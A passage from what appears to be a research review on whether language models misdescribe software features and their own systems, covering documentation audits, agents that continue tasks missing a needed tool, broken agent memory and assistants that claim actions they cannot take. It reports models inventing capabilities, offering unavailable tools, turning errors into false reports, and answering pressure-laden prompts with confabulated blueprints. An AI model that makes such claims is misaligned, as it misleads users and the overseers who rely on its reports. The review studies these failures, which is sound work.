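Neither tool covers the READMEs and manuals that users read. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) checks those documents for errors each time developers change a project. One agent compares the documents with the code, and another compares them with outside facts, such as the features of software the project relies on. Another model rejects weak reports. Across 6,000 changes to six projects, including Linux, 75% of the tool's reports were correct, 244 in all.

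In 81 of the 244 cases, the documentation gave a value or behaviour that did not match the code. One README for an image generator described a fixed 30 steps when the program's default was 9. In another 48 cases, the documentation omitted a feature, option or similar detail, so a model relying on the documentation might underclaim. Baek and colleagues did not measure how many errors their tool missed in total, but two general-purpose agents found 78 errors it missed, including 23 typos or formatting slips.

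### Stretching a source

Models also go beyond their sources when they summarise documents unrelated to software. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Twelve of the 40 responses contained errors.

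The model made up several quotations, but few of its errors involved invented facts. More often, it added an unsupported description of a source, such as its intended audience, or stated someone's opinion as fact. For example, it reported a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok as a statement that the dangers existed. Reporting a planned function as finished is a similar mistake.

This is weak evidence about software, though. The documents were journalistic and legal, one person labelled all the responses, and the tools date from mid-2025.

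### Questions about features the manual does not mention

A product may have features that its manual does not mention. *READU* made 14 of its 81 false reports because it treated a deliberately partial list or guide as complete. When a user asks about a feature that the manual omits, the right answer is usually that the manual does not show whether the product has it.

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) tested this with a Samsung television manual in *Winning Big with Small Models*. Some of their questions came from online forums, and the manual contained answers to only 26 of a sample of 100. One person asked whether the television had an antenna output and a VESA hole pattern, the standard arrangement of holes for a wall mount. The relevant passage explained only that users can connect an antenna cable, but in an example given to the study's raters, the model answered yes to both.

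The instructions for raters classed the unsupported claim about the holes as a hallucination, although it could well be true of the product. The instructions accepted the other half of the answer, even though it overextends the passage. A socket for an antenna cable is an input, and the passage mentions no output.

Three raters judged 100 answers from each model, half of them to the forum questions. They found hallucinations in 9 answers from GPT-4o and 13 from Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o correctly replied that it did not know 29 times and wrongly did so once. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

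For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database and so knew exactly what information was missing from them. Some questions were about things that appeared in none of the documents, and others were about details that a particular document left out. With inputs of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers more than 10% of the time.

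A model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how often it invented answers. With short inputs, GLM 4.5 Air answered 92% of all questions correctly and invented answers to 6% of the questions about missing information. Qwen3 235B was almost as accurate, at 89%, but invented answers to 23% of those questions. Roig works for a company, Kamiwaza AI, and the documents were not manuals. Still, the effect of length is a concern for engineering documents, which can run to hundreds of pages.

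Models can also underclaim heavily. *PCB-QA* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, PDF files of circuit-board designs and asked about the components' datasheets, which the model had to look up or recall. All of its positive answers were correct (100% precision), but its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found, was only 7%. This implies that it found only about 4% of the positive cases. It did not overclaim on these questions, but its perfect precision may be based on only a few answers.

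Some requests presuppose a feature that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 17 open-weight models received 270 programming requests that no real code could satisfy, and 33 of the requests fooled at least 16 of the models. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the model explained 15%. Sales may be another difficult setting. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models' beliefs about a product's unspecified features with their claims to buyers.

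### Which error is more common?

When agents write documentation with the code in front of them, overextension is probably more common than invention. The DoGBench audit does not count overextensions separately, but they would outnumber inventions if they appeared in more than one in six of the submissions that misstated a real feature, and Liu and colleagues found overextension in many of the cases they audited. This comparison is by submission, so it does not show how many false claims of each kind a typical submission contains.

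Invention could become more common than exaggeration when a user asks about a feature the manual never mentions, because there may be no related statement to exaggerate. The available tests cannot settle this, because Roig's questions measure only invention and Lewis and colleagues' rating scheme puts all unsupported content in one category. Researchers could test this better by asking the same models about both features that a manual describes with conditions and features that it omits, then checking every answer against the product.

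## Do models describe the system they run in accurately?

Models also report unbuilt features as finished when they document the system they run in, but the evidence is much weaker than for other software. There is no controlled test, and the closest evidence is a case study without a comparison group.

### A system that wrote its own documentation

The system in Waites's case study, the Perseverance Composition Engine, divides writing among several agents. The Composer drafts text from source documents. The Corroborator checks each draft against those documents and labels it "substantiated" or "fabricated". Drafts that pass go to the Critic, which scores them out of 100 without access to the sources. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models in January and February 2026.

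The Composer wrote the rejected drafts, so it was describing the platform it ran on. Waites does not list which parts of the source code and notes the Composer received for each project, but the Composer's standing instructions outlined the agents and their roles and explicitly forbade fabrication. The claims quoted in the case study are about what the system and its agents do, never about what "I" can do, so they are claims about a documented system, even though the Composer ran on it.

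The six rejected projects all covered the system's "institutional memory", or how it stores and retrieves finished documents. One draft credited the system with "comprehensive provenance tracking", a record of where each text came from. The Corroborator objected that the system stored the documents separately, without links between them. The draft had started from a real feature, storage, and added tracking, which was possible but not supported by the engineering documents.

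Two other drafts claimed that agents routinely used metadata, such as a document's author and date, to decide which earlier work was relevant. One was the draft that generalised from a single occasion. The Corroborator objected to the other because agents had no tool for searching metadata.

At least one of the errors seems to have been a real overclaim. Some drafts said the system adds metadata to its documents by itself, which a later project corrected. An agent called the Curator does add metadata, but only when a user directs it to. As with the Helm default, the function exists but the drafts misstated its conditions.

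Other rejected claims may have been true, because the Corroborator checked drafts only against the documents. The published paper states that retrieval "operates through metadata queries", although the Corroborator had found no tool that let agents make such queries. Perhaps the documents omitted the tool, perhaps only users could run the queries, or perhaps the published sentence is an overclaim. Waites has released the source code, so an implementation audit like the one Ikeda and Ishikawa carried out on Lita could settle the question.

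The case doesn't show that models are worse at describing their own system than at describing others. "Fabricated" verdicts were common, appearing in 120 of the 167 fact-checked projects. However, the system processed these projects while the paper was in development, so they aren't a separate group of documents on unrelated subjects. The six rejections also weren't independent. If the sources didn't properly explain how metadata worked, every draft that mentioned metadata would fail for the same reason.

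The final paper still contains a false statement about the system's history. Its limitations section cites the six rejected projects as evidence from "non-reflexive contexts", meaning cases where the system was not writing about itself. The introduction correctly presents the same projects as self-documentation. The Corroborator, the Critic and a human author checking the output all missed the error.

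Descriptions of the design also changed between versions. The Critic cannot read source documents. A draft that Waites dated 1 February places restrictions like this "at the database layer", while the 17 February version attributes them to the set of document-listing functions that each agent receives. Both could be loosely true, since the database records who may see each document, but an engineer checking the system's security would need to know which one blocks access.

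### Blueprints without a source

Khadangi (2026), in *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, asked six frontier models about their architecture, meaning the internal design of the neural network. Unlike the Composer, these models had no documents to work from. They were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each went through the same three-turn conversation in ten separate sessions.

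The opening prompt describes an imaginary performance review with a mixed audience, in which a child asks, "what would you prefer to become architecturally?" It tells the model to speak freely about the constraints of its current "backbone" (the main network), sketch the design it would have preferred, and be fully transparent. It also warns that avoiding the question could harm the children. The next turn reveals that the child is a mathematics olympiad champion who wants details, and the models commonly responded with equations. The last turn asks for a diagram of the full backbone in ASCII (keyboard characters).

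The answers became more detailed with each turn, although the models received no new information about how their developers had built them. In one or two of the ten sessions with each model, the answers looked like an internal design document, with features such as exact dimensions, pseudocode and estimates of the computation required. Khadangi uses the term "blueprint confabulation" for technical detail that is formatted like an internal specification but has no known connection to the deployed model. In psychology, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with invented detail, without intending to deceive.

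Such a blueprint can be entirely consistent, but that isn't evidence that anyone has built the network it describes. Claude Opus 5's most detailed design specified a network 8,192 units wide. A layer of that width, with the attention and feed-forward sizes the model gave, has about 0.69 billion parameters. Six such layers have about 4.1 billion, which matches the figure the model listed for the design's six-layer core.

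The dimensions in the design GPT-6 Astra wrote imply only about 0.4 billion parameters. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. The design is therefore very unlikely to describe GPT-6 Astra itself. The model did not present it as a self-description, and it wrote that it could not inspect its own implementation.

Most of the other models gave similarly careful answers in the examples Khadangi describes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had no access to OpenAI's layer specifications, and Claude Opus 5 doubted that it could examine itself at all. Claude Opus 4.8 called its design a wish list. Grok 4.6 separated what xAI had published about Grok 1 from the unpublished details of later models.

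Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It introduced a "dream" architecture, but some later passages could be read as explanations of the model as it exists. Khadangi does not report how many of the ten sessions this happened in. The prompts may be part of the cause, because the questions in the second and third turns don't specify whether "the backbone" is the current one or the imagined one.

The study gives little evidence of false claims about existing systems, because labelling features as a wish list is not a claim that the system has them, even when equations follow. Most of the detail also concerns how the network is built, such as the number of layers, rather than what a user could ask the system to do.

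The study does illustrate how an engineering format can make a guess look authoritative. Khadangi argues that readers may remember the specification but forget the caveat, or share a diagram without the paragraph that calls it hypothetical. This is plausible, especially since the caveat may be hundreds of lines above the diagram, but no readers took part in the study. Someone could test it by showing people the same design with the caveat at the top, inside the diagram or nowhere, then asking what they believe about the model.

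Most of the designs included a persistent internal workspace, a variable amount of computation, several kinds of memory and some way of checking answers. In all twenty sessions with the two Claude models, the preferred design read its input as raw bytes instead of the usual word pieces. This resemblance might also lead readers to believe the designs, but Khadangi points out that nearly all these ideas appear in published research, including a design called the Byte Latent Transformer. The resemblance fits the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' accounts of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general.

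It is unclear how strong the resemblance is, because Khadangi coded the shared features qualitatively and gives no percentages for most of them. For example, Khadangi gives GPT-6 Astra partial credit for routing work to specialist modules, although its most detailed design didn't need that mechanism. The credit may be based on other sessions.

The designs varied much more in control sessions without the child framing, though Khadangi doesn't report how many of these sessions there were. The framing combined a child audience, a child's question, a demand for transparency and a warning about harm, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Khadangi also never asked a model whose design is public only about its current architecture, which would have made it possible to score the answers as true or false.

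### Tasks with a missing tool

In the closest controlled experiment, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when their tool list lacks a tool they need. A tool list is a short engineering document about the system the model runs in.

The researchers began with tasks that agents could complete. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each one, and identified the tools that appeared in every successful attempt. They then removed those tools to create 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. For instance, a payment task might lose its only payment tool. Before starting each task, nine models had to judge whether it was feasible and reply with a stop signal if it was not.

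The table gives results for five of the nine models, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Model | Impossible tasks it continued with | Original tasks it completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The experiment scores whether a model stops when it lacks a tool the task requires, not what it says about the system's functions. Continuing is close to a false claim about what the system can do, because it implies that the model judged its tools sufficient. But a model could list its tools perfectly and still fail to foresee that the task would require one it lacked.

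Poor planning probably explains some of the errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued with 29.4% of the impossible tasks in a set of function-calling problems and 99.1% of those in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. τ-bench tasks often take many steps, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes a missing tool harder to notice. Asking the model "Do you have a tool that can change a booking?" would show whether it doesn't know which tools it has or plans poorly.

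The two models that continued least often also completed the fewest of the original tasks. They might be more willing to stop, which would be a difference in response bias. But Cheng and colleagues treat the completion rate as a measure of task skill, separate from the decision to stop, so the lower completion rates could have other causes. They did not measure how often models wrongly stopped on feasible tasks, which is needed to calculate sensitivity.

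Some of the "impossible" tasks were possible. People checked 283 of them and confirmed just over 94% as infeasible. If the rest are similar, a model that judged every task perfectly would still continue with a few percent of the set, which would account for only a small part of even GPT-5.5's 23.5%.

Two other tests are related to this question, but neither asks a model which functions it has. In *Doc2Harness* (2026), nineteen models built the harness for a coding agent from a development document, which the researchers had adapted from the user documentation of twelve existing harnesses. The score depends on whether the resulting software works, so a model could misdescribe its harness without lowering its score. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) scores what models say about their own behaviour, such as whether a model can predict that an edit to a prompt would change its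 answer.

### Products that consult their own manuals

Some companies already have models read about the products they run in. In *claude_code_docs_map.md*, Willison (2025) extracted the standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic used them to tell the model to fetch the product's online documentation whenever a user asked what Claude Code could do, or asked a question such as "are you able...". Willison found other products very bad at answering such questions and attributed this to training data that predates the products' latest versions. Microsoft gives the same reason for building a documentation lookup into one of its agents.

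Reading the documentation can stop a model from assuming a function that doesn't exist. In *What 1,192 agent conversations taught us about knowledge base search* (CNCF, 2026), a software company describes an agent in its product that can search the product's documentation. A user asked the agent to find conversations with negative sentiment, but the product had no sentiment filter. The agent read that the product records dissatisfaction as downvotes and feedback comments, and it searched for those. The company suggests that the agent would have refused or guessed without the documentation, but it did not test this. It also does not report how many of the 1,192 conversations contained a false claim about the product.

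A model can also overlook functions that its system has. In *The Agent That Didn't Know Itself*, Moore (2026) describes spending weeks asking Claude Code how to make its behaviour more consistent. It kept suggesting improvements to the written instructions and never mentioned hooks, which run fixed commands at set points in a session, or plugins, which package settings for reuse. Both were documented features. Once Moore brought them up, the agent designed a system around them.

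Then Moore's laptop crashed. In a new session, the agent read the design it had written half an hour earlier and replied, "This is a great design, but I've never heard of this plugin feature." The feature was a real part of the product the agent was running in. This is one person's recollection, and saying "never heard of" is weaker than denying that the feature exists, but it shows that a model can read about a function of its own system without recognising it as one.

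A model may also have trouble matching a product's name for a feature to its own tools. *Friction Note*, a tester's undated notes on coding agents, describes five models running in Cascade, the agent in the Windsurf code editor. The tester told each model to use "@web" to open a specific web address. According to Windsurf's documentation, "@web" forces a search, while a separate tool reads pages. All five models sensibly used the page reader, but they explained this choice only when the tester asked.

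Three models running in the same product gave conflicting explanations of "@web". Claude Opus 4.6 correctly linked it to the search tool. GPT-5.3-Codex claimed that it had used "@web" and that the command stood for the page reader. SWE-1.6 answered that it had no tool called "@web", which was true of its tool list but overlooked that "@web" is a feature of the editor. These observations are informal and the tester's instruction was contradictory, so they are weak evidence about which model is more reliable. They do suggest that a model may need more than a tool list to answer questions about the product around it.

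Researchers could fairly easily turn the invented test, in which a design document lists some functions as planned, into a direct one. They would introduce the document as a description of the assistant itself in a random half of the sessions, and as a description of a competitor's product in the other half. If the model reported more planned functions as finished when the document was said to describe the assistant, the difference would measure the effect of self-description. Leaving a few working functions out of the document would also test for underclaims and show whether the model relies on the document or its tool list when the two disagree.

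## Did the functions an agent describes ever run?

Code may never run, or may run without effect, so checking an agent's description of itself means finding out what the system did while people were using it. Ikeda and Ishikawa did this for Lita, their companion chatbot, and described the method in general terms so that others can use it on any deployed agent with a memory.

### How an implementation audit works

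The auditor needs the agent's description of itself, its users' judgements of that description, the logs of everything the agent wrote to memory, and the source code it ran on. The audit then has five steps:

1. Break the self-description into separate claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. For each claim, identify the mechanism that should make it true, and decide where the evidence would be.
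3. Compare the users' judgements with the logs and the code.
4. If a mechanism never ran, replay the logged data through a repaired version of it. (This step is optional.)
5. Report the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

When an agent claims "I understand your interests", a survey can show whether users believe it, and inspecting the code and logs can show whether the mechanism behind it ran. Both are needed to find a claim that people accept even though its mechanism never worked.

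An auditor can mark a claim "unresolved" but must give a reason, such as that nobody checked it or that the records don't contain enough evidence to settle it. A claim may still be true when the mechanism it describes is broken, because the agent may achieve the same thing in another way.

The second step depends on how well the auditor understands the design. Ikeda and Ishikawa built Lita, so they knew what each part was for. An outsider usually wouldn't have the logs or the code.

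### What happened to Lita's observations

Lita ran in Slack, a workplace messaging app, on the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B. Its nine users were IT consultants at the researchers' company. Its three layers of memory held facts about each user, a "user model" of each person's habits, and a "self-narrative" of Lita's observations about itself. The layer of facts worked, but the other two shared a faulty test for matching entries.

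Suppose Lita noted in Japanese that a user likes talking about food. A new observation started with a confidence of 0.3. A later observation that matched it should have raised that confidence by 0.1 instead of being saved as a duplicate, and one that contradicted it should have lowered it by 0.15. So when the user brought up food again the next week, the entry's confidence should have risen to 0.4.

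To decide whether two entries matched, the code converted both to lower case, split them at spaces and looked for at least three shared pieces. This can work in English, where "likes talking about food" and "enjoys talking about food" share three words. But the Japanese entries had no spaces, so the code treated each one as a single piece, and even two identical entries would have shared only one. The second observation about food therefore became a new entry with a confidence of 0.3, and so did every later one.

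The user model could hold three observations in each of four categories. When a category was full, the system removed the entry with the lowest confidence. Since every entry had a confidence of 0.3, in practice it removed the oldest, whether that entry recorded a long-standing habit or a passing remark.

Lita recorded 402 observations about its users and kept 106 to the end of the study, discarding 73.6%. The faulty test was not responsible for all of this loss, because each of the ten accounts in the logs, including Ikeda's pilot account, could hold only 12 observations. A working system would also have kept at most 120 separate entries, but it would have counted repeated observations towards existing entries and kept those with the most support. The limit also helps explain why Lita kept only 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant but 10 of 15 about the quietest.

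The design included a weekly step to condense the self-narrative, but the deployed code never called that step.

To see whether Lita would have developed a stable account of itself if the matching test had worked, Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the 184 self-narrative entries with GPT-4o deciding which ones matched. When GPT-4o had to find the same specific realisation in both entries, it merged only one. When it could merge any entry that added nothing new about Lita, it merged 47, and two entries reached 0.7, the level at which the system treats an entry as settled.

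Both numbers are uncertain. Two people who judged 100 pairs of entries by the looser rule agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02). Correcting GPT-4o's results against the human judgements gave central estimates of 37.5% to 63% of entries merged, depending on whose judgements were used. A working test would clearly have changed what Lita stored, but might still have left few settled entries.

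### What users could and could not check

After the month, the nine users read a short self-portrait presented as Lita's own and rated seven statements about its character. They agreed with the four about style 72% of the time and with the three about relationships 22% of the time. Other questions covered memory. Except where it gives a number of people, the table shows average ratings as a percentage of the scale, so 50% is the midpoint.

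| Claim about Lita | Users' rating | What the records showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sensitive to sound | 72% | Words about sound in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Remembered earlier conversations | 67% | All 253 stored facts survived, and Lita retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
| Understood my interests | 50% | Observations never merged, and most disappeared | Designed mechanism never ran; understanding by other routes unresolved |
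| Changes and grows through conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | Self-narrative entries never merged | Designed mechanism never ran; change by other routes unresolved |

It is unresolved whether Lita understood users' interests. The system still gave the model some of the surviving observations when the model wrote replies, and Lita could have understood a user's interests partly from those.

Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can judge claims about an agent's visible behaviour or about their own relationship with it, but not claims about what happens inside its memory. A user notices when Lita recalls something and may notice when it forgets, but discarding an observation has no visible effect. Users could ask Lita to list what it had stored about them, but the list didn't show how much it had discarded.

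The argument is sound, but the ratings are weak evidence that anyone was misled. Of the three memory layers, users rated the working one highest. They gave a neutral rating to the claim behind the broken user model. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita changes through conversations, and five neither agreed nor disagreed. Someone who had seen the logs might have answered similarly. But the users may have had other reasons for their answers. Seven of the nine usually talked to Lita for less than five minutes at a time, which leaves little time to feel understood. The rating for recall is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 82%.

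All nine users were colleagues of the people who built Lita. They answered anonymously, so nobody can check whether the users whose observations Lita discarded most also felt least understood. Claude Opus 4.6, rather than Lita, used the self-narrative to draft the statements that users rated, and Ikeda revised them. The statement about changing and growing condensed 33 notes about small changes into one sweeping claim, so a user could reject the claim and still accept many of the notes.

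People notice many failures that automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran around the clock. People looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the tests kept passing. In four incidents, the model turned errors into plausible but false reports. In one of these, a bug saved an error page as if it were data, and the model used it to write an analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

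But the person reading the output was Wu, who owned and ran the system and knew what it should produce. The 70% also covers only failures that somebody eventually found. A fault like Lita's, which makes the replies less informed but leaves them fluent, could easily go unnoticed.

Ordinary users often know much less about how memory works. Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that an assistant's memory lasts only as long as one chat. Software developers have trouble too. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents, and 11 could not confirm which rules in their configuration files the agent had followed.

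The researchers then built a tool that shows developers what an agent has stored and which memories it is using. In an experiment with 132 people, those who had the tool did better on programming tasks than those with automatic memory or hand-written memory files, which suggests that showing people the memory helps. However, the agent reports which memories it used, so someone would still have to check this self-description against the logs.

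### Other memories that failed silently

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure similar to Lita's in CUGA, an assistant made by IBM. One route through its code never called the function that writes memories, so the store never grew beyond its initial contents. The team tested the assistant on 50 tasks before discovering the fault and found that memory had no significant effect, but this result was no evidence about whether a working memory helps. After the fault was repaired, memory raised the share of tasks completed from 87.8% to 93.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash, though the improvement with GPT-4.1 was within the noise.

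Jayaram and colleagues advise developers to check that the number of stored memories grows. That check would have caught the fault in CUGA, but Lita would have passed it because its faulty layers received hundreds of new entries.

A memory system can even keep updating an entry without learning anything. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, found this in their own product, which has a component that should learn which search methods return useful memories. For each option, the component keeps one running count for success and another for failure, and estimates the option's usefulness as the successes divided by the total. Two other parts of the program used different identifiers for the same thing, so feedback from users never arrived. The system recorded every use as neutral instead, adding half a point to each count. If both counts start at a, the estimate after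 n uses is

(a + n/2) / (2a + n) = 1/2

which is where it started. After 5,657 uses, the estimate had not moved for any of the 459 options. The growing counts also made the estimates harder to shift if real feedback ever did arrive.

Bhardwaj and colleagues withdrew their published claims about this learning component. They distinguish whether a mechanism is in the code, whether the running program reaches it, and whether it then has an effect. CUGA's code had a function for writing memories, but part of the program never reached it. Lita's merge test ran whenever there was something to compare, but it had no effect.

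Sometimes a function works but the model doesn't use it. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents had a connected memory tool and instruction files that mentioned memory 32 times, yet they made 0–1 voluntary writes across five runs. In another run, the memory already held four notes relevant to the task, but the agent never consulted them in 114 turns. Such an agent would be overclaiming if it said it had been saving memories, even though it is able to save them.

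### Twenty-five modules with impressive names

Lita's merge rule was a reasonable mechanism with a bug, but in other systems the code does nothing like what its name suggests. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an open-source project they do not name, which surrounds a language model with 25 modules. Many have names from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning", and the documentation lists them as capabilities.

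The study began with a static audit, in which four AI agents read the code without running it. For each module, they reported what it computes, whether that is a real algorithm or something simpler such as a fixed table, whether the result reaches any output, and what side effects the module has. A result counted only if it could influence what the program did next or the content it returned.

None of the 25 modules influenced the program's decisions. In 18 of them, the result never reached any output. Four more only added decoration or unused data to the output, such as a label in front of a reply. Another called a language model but did not use seven values it had just computed, and the remaining two either discarded their results or reported success for actions that had not happened.

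The team then wrote down what they expected to find and ran experiments on 11 modules. One was called "global workspace", after a theory of consciousness in which pieces of information compete for a limited space and the system broadcasts the winner to all its parts. A module that did this would have to respond to its input. Chen and colleagues gave it 200 different inputs and got the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, every time. The code took the importance of each item from a fixed table of four values (0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5) and never read the content.

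The "causal reasoning" module did no better. It got the direction of cause and effect right exactly half the time, as often as guessing would.

The team made 61 predictions, five of them about a second system, and 53 came true. They had already read the code by then, which makes the result less impressive. The 11 experiments are more useful as a check on the AI agents' reading of the code, and none contradicted it. The verdicts on the other 14 modules rest on that reading alone, and no second auditor checked them. A single project also can't show how common such modules are.

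Some of the modules could be repaired. A planning module solved one of 36 test tasks as shipped, and all 36 after the researchers fixed five faults. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, so the result shows that the planner can work, but not that it plans well. Lita's merge rule has the same kind of fault as the planner. The causal reasoning module has nothing to repair, because nobody wrote the part that reasons about causes.

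Documentation can also name code that doesn't exist. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 59 popular GitHub projects that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. In 25 of them (42%), the documentation refers to at least one Python file that the project does not contain. Of the 186 missing files, 159 (85.5%) had never existed in any public version.

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of these files were plans written up as if they were finished. That may be right, but a project's history doesn't show why a file is missing. A few of the references they checked by hand were placeholders, such as `your_code.py`. Two projects account for 83 of the 159 files, so the percentage mostly reflects a few developers.

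### How a false label becomes a false claim

A developer who names a fixed table "global workspace" has mislabeled it. If an assistant reads that name and tells a user that it has a global workspace, the model has made a false claim. The model may have reported its source faithfully, as when it repeats an over-promise in documentation, but the user still gets a false answer. The assistant might also never repeat the label to a user. In the 25-module audit, Chen and colleagues examined code and documentation but did not test what the system told its users about itself.

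In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", which are names for what the programmer would like the code to do, as the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains. According to Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, McDermott suggested replacing such a name with a meaningless symbol, like G1073, and seeing whether the program still looks impressive.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, ran a very similar test on language models. They showed each model a piece of code with two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to a different program, and asked it to choose. Then they changed the names in the code without changing what the code did, using either meaningless names such as `var0` or names from the other program.

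| Model | Correct with original names | With meaningless names | With misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost as well with meaningless names as with the originals, so they could tell from the code which description was right. But misleading names led them to choose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time, so a false label can override evidence a model can read. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that outdated comments and inconsistent descriptions inside the code can steer models in the same way.

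These are old models, and current ones may be much harder to mislead. Names also matter less when the answer is easy to find in the code. Shen and colleagues asked models for a variable's data type when the surrounding lines made it clear, and a misleading name changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. It is harder to tell whether a "global workspace" broadcasts anything, because the relevant code may be spread over many files, so a model is probably more likely to rely on the name.

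Labels can also enter an agent's account of itself through its prompts. Ikeda and Ishikawa gave the self-narrative of their agent, Lita, a category called "growth". They also prompted the model to record what it had noticed about itself and gave two example openings, and 99.5% of the 184 entries began with one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 later condensed the entries under "growth" into the statement that Lita feels itself changing and growing. Ikeda and Ishikawa acknowledge that Lita made this claim because they had asked it to. At that point, nobody had checked whether any change had accumulated.

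## Do models claim tools, powers or reading they do not have?

Users could not see inside Lita's memory, but researchers can more easily check an assistant's claim that it called the police or read a file. Some of these claims are false because the system lacks the function, and others because it has the function but didn't use it.

### Assistants that claimed to intervene

Lee gave each of eight models a role, such as assistant at a water park or a bar, followed by a message about an injury or a dispute. None of the models had any tools. In one scenario, a plane passenger had a coffee burn, and a version of Gemma replied that it was going to "gently fan your arm with my hand".

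Lee ran 17 scenarios 100 times with each model. In some scenarios one person described what had happened, and in others the people involved spoke to each other in front of the assistant. The table shows how often the models claimed actions or abilities they lacked. The columns for service settings average six situations at a water park, bar, restaurant, park and library.

| Model | Service setting, one speaker | Service setting, several speakers | Conflict between partners, several speakers |
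|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 81% | 6% |

Lee's count of false claims includes offers as well as reports of action. "Do you want me to call the staff?" counted as false because the assistant had no way to call anyone. The rule makes sense, since a user might accept the offer and wait for help, but it means the table doesn't show how often a model said help was already on its way.

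All eight models made more false claims in service settings when several people spoke. The instructions for those scenarios also specified a response format, so the number of speakers may not be the only cause.

The models made far fewer false claims in cases of violence between partners, even when a blade was involved. Lee argues this is because safety training gives models a standard response to partner violence, such as referring the user to a crisis line, but none for a fight over a place by the pool. When one person described partner violence, no model made a false claim, and every model mentioned a crisis line in at least 76% of sessions.

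That fits the explanation, but Lee had no access to the models' training data and used only one wording per scenario, so something else about the scenarios could have caused the difference. The standard response also didn't always prevent false claims. Gemini and Gemma each made them in 40% of sessions in one version of the partner scenario.

Adding a person who could act had mixed effects on false claims. In one version of the plane scenario, a crew member asked the assistant for help with the burn. Compared with the version where only the passenger spoke, false claims fell from 33% to 0% for Llama and from 95% to 35% for Qwen, but rose from 0% to 100% for Grok. Lee suspects that Grok was acting out an imagined scene.

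Lee recommends that developers tell an assistant what it cannot do. This is sensible, but none of the 17 scenarios included such a statement, so the experiments do not show how much it would help.

### Offering tools that are not on the list

A tool list describes at least part of what a model's system can do, but models sometimes offer functions that aren't on it. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models reply to users after a tool returned its result. The models' input included definitions of all the available tools.

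The researchers labelled a reply "Missing Tool" when it mentioned an action or ability that no available tool could supply, such as offering to book a table when there was no booking tool. This was the main error in about 500 replies, which is 23.3% of the 2,155 replies that contained an error and between 5% and 6% of the 9,163 the models wrote.

The figure is approximate because language models did the labelling and each reply could receive only one label. The count may therefore leave out replies that offered a missing tool but were labelled for a more prominent error. The largest of the four models had 26 billion parameters, and frontier models may offer missing tools less often. Still, the result suggests that giving a small model an accurate tool list is not enough to stop it from offering other tools.

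### Programming assistants that "read" the link

O'Brien and colleagues studied what happened when users asked the free chat service for functions it did not have. They screened 11,429 conversations containing Python code and found 450 in which a user seemed to expect such a function. The table shows the four most common requests and how often the assistant explicitly said it could not do something.

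| What the user wanted | Conversations | Explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% |
| Work out a calculation | 85 | 25.9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Produce an image, plot, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% |

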